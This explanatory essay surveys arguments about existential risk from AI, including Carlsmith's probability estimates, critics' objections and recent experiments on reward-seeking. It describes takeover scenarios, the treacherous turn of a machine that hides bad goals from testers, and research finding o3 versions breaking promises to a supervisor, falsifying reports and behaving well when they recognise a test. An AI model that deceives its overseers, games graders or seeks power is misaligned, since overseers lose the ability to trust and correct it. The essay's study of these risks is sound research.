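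Whether this kind of improvement would be explosive depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next improvement is no harder, the successor takes six months, the machine after that takes three, and any number of generations fits into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels the added speed and every generation takes a year. Good's argument shows that there is a feedback loop, but not which of these cases is closer to the truth.

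MIRI expects large gains partly for physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI can be as simple as connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology at the same speed, because experiments take time, but expects them to work around this with simulations and very small machinery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a milder scenario, in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. It treats a takeover by AI as one danger of such a period, along with a takeover by the people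 who control the AI.

Bostrom argued in 2014 that an intelligence explosion could put a single machine so far ahead that nothing could stop it, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith argues that many systems built by many organisations could each gain some power, and that the total could be enough even without a sudden explosion or a single dominant machine. These systems might copy themselves, break into computers, earn or steal money, pay people to work for them and influence politics. He does not think they would be certain to succeed, because people would have advantages too, including AI systems that worked as intended and an infrastructure built for humans. Slower progress would also give people time to respond to smaller failures with recalls, laws and even international bans.

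So the danger depends on how powerful the machine is relative to people. It has to be strong enough that they can no longer stop it by the time they realise what it is doing. It does not have to be better than people at everything, or as clever as physics allows.

### No second attempt

People could find the Therac-25's fault by testing it and repair the 737 MAX's software after the crashes, because neither system acted to stop them. A system that planned how to thwart its testers would prevent people from doing either.

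Bostrom calls the worst version of this a treacherous turn. While a machine is weak, people will retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaves, so good behaviour serves almost any goal. Once it is strong enough to resist, good behaviour no longer serves the goals that people would object to. A machine with a bad goal could therefore pass the same tests as a machine with a good one. Carlsmith describes a simple precedent that involved no planning. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studied simulated organisms, wanted to limit how fast they reproduced, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment and carried on outside it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

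In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe a gap between the period when a failed AI system cannot kill everyone and the period when it can. In a review of the book, Steven Adler explains that developers can test their safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try. Slow progress does not obviously help. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that developers who cross the gap in small steps still have to rely on methods they tested on one side to work on the other. But smaller steps would make the last harmless system more like the first dangerous one, so tests on the harmless one should be better evidence of whether the methods will work on the dangerous one.

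A superintelligent system has to be safer than an ordinary machine because nobody would survive a fatal failure to learn from it and try again. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of a fatal failure and that the failures are independent. After a hundred such systems, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an engineered virus that could kill nearly the entire population if it escaped. He observes that a building storing such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, even though a bridge doesn't need to.

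### "Everyone, everywhere on Earth"

Yudkowsky and Soares state the conclusion more strongly than anyone discussed so far. Lawfare, a law and policy publication, quotes them as saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has the same outline as Bostrom's, but it begins with how developers train AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare modern systems to plants that a gardener waters without knowing any genetics. Developers cannot tell from a system's weights what it will do in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as a warning. It favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose,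 which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for helpfulness to produce drives that are just as loosely connected to human welfare, and they expect the difference to show when a machine has far more control over its surroundings than it had in training. The machine would not have to hate people to harm them, just as people destroy the forests orangutans live in even though most would like orangutans to thrive.

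They also think the outcome is easier to predict than how it would come about. A chess player facing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. The analogy works best if a contest with a superintelligent machine resembles chess, where both sides start with equal forces and the stronger player needs no supplies or laboratories.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest of these claims. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people "might make a mistake", whereas they say that, with present methods, people will. They predict that everyone will die, while Carlsmith's argument is about the loss of control, which some or all people might survive. Their conclusion applies to careful developers as well as reckless ones. Although their thesis is about superintelligence, they illustrate it with a fictional story in which an AI comparable to a "moderately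 genius human" defeats humanity because it can copy itself, think faster and work without rest.

But the claim is conditional on somebody building the machine with current methods, and it comes with no estimate of how likely that is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90%, an estimate that is also conditional, in this case on governments not responding aggressively and soon.

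Such high confidence is hard to reach when a conclusion depends on several steps. With five independent steps, each has to be about 98% likely for the conclusion to be 90% likely. MIRI would reject this way of counting because it thinks many different paths lead to the same outcome, and that almost any goal a superintelligence might have would be fatal to people. On that view, only one of the paths has to work, but the argument depends heavily on the claim that almost any goal would be fatal. The evolutionary comparison supports the idea that training produces unintended goals, but it gives much less support to the idea that nearly all of those goals would leave no room for human life, since people have a sweet tooth and still look after themselves and their children fairly well.

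### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021, while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and set out the argument so that readers could dispute each step separately. He chose 2070 as the end date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The argument concerns systems with his three properties: advanced capabilities, planning, and an understanding of what power would let them do. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

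| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | Whether the danger can arise |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Whether the danger can arise |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Whether the fault is likely to get into use |
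| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Whether there is serious harm |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Whether the harm is permanent |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Whether most of the future's value is gone |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He gives the second premise 80%, since the world might instead run on specialised systems without much planning ability. He is least comfortable with the third premise. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power in any circumstances, but developers only need one that doesn't seek it in the circumstances it actually meets. Tests, regulation and the fear of liability might also keep many bad systems out of use. But a system could look safer than it is,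 and competition could lead companies to take the risk. On the fourth premise, he expects smaller failures to give warning before one causes a trillion dollars of damage. He puts the chance of avoiding that damage at 35%, partly because people might heed the warnings.

Carlsmith's fourth premise sets the threshold for serious harm at a trillion 2021 dollars, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites an estimate that the Chernobyl disaster cost about $770 billion, and another estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 in the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Society recovered from all of these disasters, even though Covid-19, by that estimate, cost many times his threshold.

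The last two premises separate serious harm from existential harm. The fifth is a prediction about who would win and whether the result would last, while the sixth is a value judgement, like the judgement of whether the bloodless takeover in the first section's table was existential. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought very much about the sixth. Someone who thinks that the machines' own lives could be worth a great deal, or that they would treat people well, might give it a probability far below 95% without disputing any of the earlier premises.

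### Where the probability falls

Carlsmith reports only the final product, but his figures also show how likely the process is to stop at each stage.

| Outcome by 2070 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI never causes $1 trillion of damage in this way | 100% − 13.52% | 86.5% |
| It causes that damage, but humanity does not permanently lose power | 13.52% × 60% | 8.1% |
| Humanity permanently loses power, but this is not an existential catastrophe | 5.41% × 5% | 0.3% |
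| Existential catastrophe | 5.41% × 95% | 5.1% |

On Carlsmith's figures, if power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, there is a 38% chance that the outcome is existential (40% × 95%) and a 62% chance that it isn't. Humanity would get through most such disasters, but in more than a third of them it would permanently lose control over its own future. If the sixth premise stays at 95%, the existential outcome becomes the more likely one once the probability of the fifth premise rises from 40% to a little above 50%.

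The 8.1% is only a rough measure of recoverable harm. It covers everything from a trillion dollars in losses to a war that kills billions, and some of those disasters could do permanent damage without putting machines in charge. It also includes any struggle still going on in 2070. It excludes AI harm unrelated to power-seeking, such as a trillion-dollar software failure. The 5.1% also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises exactly.

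Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, and so treat each premise as more independent than it is. An argument with many premises can also produce a low answer simply because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to any of them. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he was already used to the first answer. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also mentions that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the same premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer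 4%.

Carlsmith's 5% and MIRI's 90% are estimates of different things. Carlsmith's estimate includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070. If they are possible and the incentives to build them are strong, his estimate is about 10% (5.1% ÷ 52%). The systems he considers may also be much weaker than a superintelligence. Most of the disagreement remains after accounting for these differences, and it concerns his third, fourth and fifth premises: whether developers can avoid building dangerous systems, whether they will use them anyway, and whether people can still recover after the first serious failures.

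In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the individual premises, so it is unclear how the chance of serious but survivable harm changed. If he reached an existential probability of 10% by raising only the probabilities of the first four premises, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure that stopped short of permanent disempowerment would be about 16%. If he reached it by raising only the fifth, from 40% to about 78%, that chance would fall to 3%.

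## What are the main objections to the argument?

Most critics of the argument accept that AI can do serious harm but reject the step from there to existential catastrophe, though they disagree about where the argument fails. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of these premises.

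The three philosophers describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody builds an extremely powerful system. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy people. In oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

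Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI governs but people run their own private lives, which Carlsmith would count as a permanent loss of power. Humanity might also eventually recover from the population collapse, so their definition of destruction only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe.

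Asking critics for survival stories shifts the burden of proof, because they then have to explain how humanity survives as well as find fault with predictions of disaster.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine takes seven and a half months to double its intelligence. Just before 18 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as when it started, and at 18 months its intelligence becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks those who predict such an intelligence explosion must provide extraordinary evidence, and that past growth can't supply it because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous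 model from 1960 it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion.

He expects a slowdown partly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed far more labour and money to keep up the pace.

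AI research differs from these cases because a new drug can't help to discover the next one, whereas a better AI system can. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard model of this feedback. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If the available computing power is fixed, the amount of AI labour grows in step with A, and efficiency improves at a rate proportional to

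A^(1 + λ − β)

Here β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help, given that they duplicate some of each other's work. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3, and the percentage growth rate keeps rising even though each idea is harder to find than the last. If β is 1.2 instead, the exponent is 0.6 and the percentage growth rate falls. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion is impossible in this model only if β is at least λ.

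The need for human labor may also slow the process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks still need humans. In this model, research speeds up only as fast as effective computing power grows or the share of tasks that need humans shrinks, whichever is slower.

Ord himself doubts that growth could approach infinity. For that to happen, the time needed for each round of improvement would have to shrink towards zero, and he thinks some steps will always take a minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into fast exponential growth, and then level off. Growth could still be very fast. If each round doubled a system's capability and took at least a month, capability could grow about four-thousandfold in a year.

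AI already helps to improve AI, as in the model of an explosion. Ord notes that people have used it to find better methods for training neural networks, multiply matrices more efficiently, help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. They show that the feedback exists, but not whether λ is greater than β. Ord also warns that, outside the simple model, rapid gains over a limited period can't show whether growth will run away.

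Thorstad's case is strong against the most extreme predictions but much weaker against moderate ones. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on the philosophers' criticisms, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Cappelen and colleagues add that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and its weapons could also defeat humanity. If Thorstad is right, a sudden takeover by one vastly superior machine is very unlikely, but humanity could still lose control more slowly, and much weaker systems would still cause recoverable harm, as they already do.

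### Proving theorems and inventing concepts

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI can keep improving itself. He argues that AI has not shown it can invent new concepts. He wrote in October 2026, after OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts. He accepts that many of the results are correct, but denies that proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics.

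Klainerman illustrates the difference with two mathematicians of the early nineteenth century. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks that AI can do what Abel did but has not shown that it can do what Galois did. Current systems improve at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

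He also compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in the laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can reproduce many of the processes in a cell, but they can't get them to sustain one another. Similarly, he argues, AI that improves particular algorithms under human direction is a long way from AI that keeps improving without people. The comparison is imperfect because chemists have never had a working cell of their own making to start from, whereas AI companies already run the whole cycle of research, training and testing with people in it. They can hand tasks over to AI one at a time, and the cycle could become dangerously fast before AI did all of them.

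By then AI had produced work on four of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Besides Navier–Stokes, Klainerman mentions the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. He finds the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but thinks it reveals little about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical. In July, before these results, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible.

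AI's work on these four problems doesn't refute Klainerman, because people had posed them all long before. But his distinction between solving problems and inventing concepts is less clear than it looks. Galois developed his theory while working on a question others had posed, and an AI system could do the same.

A machine might not need new concepts to be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform people at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and political strategy, and people have seized power throughout history without making scientific discoveries. If Klainerman is right, the most dramatic route to existential catastrophe is ruled out, but he still expects serious harm to be possible. He lists the concentration of power, manipulation, the use of force, and unintended failures of control.

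### A ban

Humanity could also choose not to build such systems. Cappelen and colleagues consider banning anything more powerful than current AI, all machine learning, and even artificial computation, for instance by outlawing programming languages. Governments could enforce the narrower bans by controlling the special chips that large models need, which are scarce and very hard to make.

The obstacles to a ban are mostly political. Governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Even if they did, each company and country would gain from continuing to develop AI, while everyone shared the risk. A ban would also have to last, because Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years.

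They see an accident as one of the likelier ways to bring about a ban. A small accident probably wouldn't persuade anyone, and one large enough to persuade everyone is less likely. People would also have to blame AI itself and believe that no minor repair would prevent another accident. The Therac-25 and 737 MAX disasters would not have met that last condition, because in both cases the makers could fix the machine. Even a large number of deaths may not be enough, since cars kill more than a million people a year and governments have not banned them.

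Cappelen and colleagues' argument suggests that safety research could make human extinction more likely by preventing smaller accidents. In one of their scenarios, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they want more work on turning accidents and near misses into bans.

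Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher who replied to them, objects on moral grounds that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect others. She doesn't expect careful reflection to produce a ban either. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that governments should avoid policies with a real chance of very serious harm. It permits each new AI system considered on its own, because each adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but it might forbid all the systems taken together.

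A ban on the most powerful systems would remove much of the existential risk but would not prevent the harm that weaker ones do. Only a ban on all computing would have prevented the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. If it takes a disaster to bring about a ban, humanity will have suffered a recoverable catastrophe before the ban can prevent an existential one.

### Goals and power

If powerful AI systems do arrive, people could survive without making them benevolent. Cappelen and colleagues point out that indifference would be enough, because a machine that cared only about abstract mathematics, or that left to explore space, would not have to harm anyone. Proponents of the instrumental convergence thesis reply that even the mathematical machine could use more computers, but several philosophers doubt that the thesis is strong enough to rule out harmless indifference.

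In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational machine would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, and that give it more options later. He found no similar tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the thesis supports a prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

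A hypothetical example shows where a preference for more options comes from. A machine can either stop now or continue and then choose among three other outcomes. If its ranking of the four outcomes is random, it will prefer to continue in three cases out of four and to stop in the other. This is a real bias towards continuing, but it falls well short of a reason to take over the world.

The best reply to Gallow's calculation is that nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. Cappelen and colleagues observe that companies want AI workers that pursue long-term goals for one firm in competition with others, so the work itself involves conflict with some people. Developers also wouldn't be satisfied with an indifferent machine. If the first superintelligence left for space, the laboratory that built it would start work on one that stayed and was useful. But companies also train their systems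 to follow instructions and accept correction. Gallow's calculation is therefore less informative about real systems because their goals aren't random, but this doesn't show that they are more dangerous than his random ones.

Adam Bales questions an assumption behind many of the older examples, that an advanced AI would act as if it were maximising a single quantity. The usual defence is that any other agent could be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it ran out of money. Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that this defence fails. A system can avoid the trap by refusing any trade that would complete the circle, without putting everything it values on one scale. His objection weakens the case for expecting something like Bostrom's solar-system calculator,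 which values one thing without limit. It has less force against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that a system make plans and understand what power would let it do.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal. An agent with general intelligence whose goal was to make paperclips could ask whether that was worth doing. If the two claims use different senses of "intelligence", they can't be combined to conclude that AI poses an existential risk.

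A defender of the argument can answer that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. A machine that was better than people at research, persuasion and hacking could defeat them whether or not it ever questioned its goal. Reflection might not help either, because the machine would have to judge its goal by some standard, and its only standard might be the goal itself. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore works best under two assumptions, neither of which seems obvious: that an agent can't become very good at getting things done across many fields without also becoming able to revise its aims, and that revising them tends to make them better.

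These objections barely address serious harm. Müller and Cannon explicitly accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. OpenAI's racing boat and the Robodebt scheme both followed faulty objectives without seeking power.

### Chances to intervene

People might also stop a dangerous system before it could do irreversible damage. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. To do without people, a rogue superintelligence would need fully automated mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations, along with the supply chains that connect them. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider. Until that economy existed, a superintelligence would presumably realise that it needed humanity and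 try to preserve it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025) reconstruct this argument and separate the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They are not convinced that the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do widespread damage.

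Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful that people could choose not to build a dangerous AI. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose solution to a malevolent doomsday computer is "don't build one". But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023.

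Their reply about the later checkpoints assumes a great deal about what intelligence can achieve. A machine with money and stolen passwords could pay people to mine copper, but it would still depend on them. That would give it a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge, so the objection is stronger against extinction than against disempowerment. It also weakens as robots take over more of the work. The objection hardly applies to the risk of serious harm. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally help to kill millions of people, for example if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons, and they think a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one.

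The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the slow spread of technology is a protection. *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and changing how organisations work, which is much slower. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to prove reliable at less important tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. People would also keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

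A system that behaved well only while it was weak would pass early tests, a problem Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Some organisations also hand over control faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, as Replit and Amazon did when they gave coding agents enough access to delete live systems. And AI companies can use their own models for research before the rest of the economy adopts them, so an intelligence explosion could in principle begin inside a single company.

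In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both groups agreed that a much stronger form of general AI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether such systems will arrive soon and how quickly they would spread. If AI remains a normal technology, existential risk from a runaway system is low, but accidents, misuse and growing inequality remain risks, as they have been with earlier technologies.

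### Human failings

Some critics argue that the danger comes from people instead of machines, because developers are careless, users trust AI too much and regulators miss things. They say there are good reasons to correct these failings anyway, and that doing so would also reduce any existential risk, so nobody needs to devote much effort to studying a takeover by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty.

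Critics agree that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people corrected ordinary failings, as the histories of AECL, Boeing and Robodebt suggest. But they doubt that human failings explain every case. Several research groups could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender of the argument could call the failure to coordinate a human failing too, but then every technological disaster would count as one, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most, people might also have to study the very scenarios that, according to the argument, they should ignore. Even if the argument is sound, existential risk and the risk of serious harm would both remain, and the argument would show only that the same precautions work against them.

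Human failings also make oversight harder. Cappelen and colleagues argue that nearly every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a person who monitors the system or a switch that has to work. Even small risks add up over thousands of years, or across a hundred superintelligences that each have a 1% chance of a fatal failure. AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times, when systems gain abilities that existing methods were not designed for. They also think developers would be tempted to use any spare safety margin to build more powerful systems. Humanity's chances would be much better if the risk fell steadily, as it might once people learned to manage these systems.

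### Rough probabilities of doom

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by treating the four stories as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. They estimate how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply those probabilities. The results vary widely across their examples.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
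|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and so estimates a chance of destruction 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues find such optimism unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. For example, to keep the risk at or below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work (20% × 25% = 5%).

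New evidence about one layer can change the overall estimate less than one might expect. If AI's progress in 2026 persuaded the moderate optimist to cut the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 5%, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25% to about 12%. The estimate also depends on how the layers affect each other. Systems that deceived the people who tested their goals would probably also deceive the people monitoring them, so a failure of alignment makes oversight less likely to succeed. If this lowered oversight's chance of success from 50% to 20%, the moderate optimist's original estimate would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

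Leonard Dung, a philosopher who also replied to the paper, thinks the method tends to overestimate the danger because it is easy to overlook ways humanity could survive. For example, many superhuman systems with different goals might stop one another from taking over. Arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, since they can overlook ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung proposes using survival stories to set an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe and arguments like Carlsmith's to set a lower bound. These bounds would hold only if the individual probabilities were about right, and at present they are mostly guesses.

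Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the same method can be used by readers who care more about catastrophes that kill millions, and jokingly call the result "P(gloom)" instead of "P(doom)". But the two calculations can't use the same numbers. An accident that killed millions and led to a permanent ban would count as survival when calculating P(doom) but as a catastrophe when calculating P(gloom). An AI plateau would also do less to prevent gloom than doom, because a system doesn't have to be extremely powerful to help kill millions.

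Vredenburgh argues that a plateau in AI capabilities might not rule out doom either. Drawing on work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she describes risks that build up gradually as governments, armies and businesses come to depend on connected AI systems. She compares this to a financial crisis. Banks reduce their reserves over many years without any of them meaning to wreck the economy, and lending between them hides the weakness until a shock brings many down together. Ordinary AI systems could weaken society in a similar way even if they never became more capable, and there might be no smaller accident beforehand as a warning.

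## What do today's AI systems show?

Carlsmith's argument depends partly on whether developers will train systems with aims nobody intended and then use them anyway. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, but they can check whether training gives today's systems unintended aims and whether the systems act on them. In 2026, besides experiments, they could study real incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

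### Working for the grader

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want. It may instead learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is hard to spot because it behaves as developers want as long as the grader rewards the right things.

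*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers call this changing the model's "beliefs", meaning information it acts on as if it were true.

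They then gave both copies a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish its coding job. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
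|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to cheat. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the late version became honest when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the job done. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

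Højmark and colleagues also tested choices of coding style where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law hardly changed. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and patchy in the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

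To check the method, they trained three models, each to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then tried to recover each model's target. The method usually worked, but in three of the four tests it failed to show that the user-pleasing model favoured users over the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the gap in favour of the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified original. In the other, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

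The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. Some models recognised simpler versions of the experiment as a test, and GPT-5.5 then sided with the users. A good score on a safety test may therefore show only that a model has identified what the test rewards. This is a mild form of the problem behind Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it doesn't require a plan to seize power.

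### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood have proposed a mathematical framework to explain why traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. A simpler toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests the same.

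Suppose, for illustration, that training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced by at most 1,000 of them, or by only ten if there are a thousand kinds of task. Working out what the grader will reward helps with every kind of task, so it can be reinforced by all 10,000 in either case. Reward-seeking could therefore start out rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough.

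But trying to do what the user wants also works on many kinds of task, so varied training could spread that tendency too. OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at beneficial traits, improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks. The improvement extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Each time a grader rewards something the user would not want, though, a reward-seeker scores higher than a model that is trying to help, so much depends on how often graders make mistakes.

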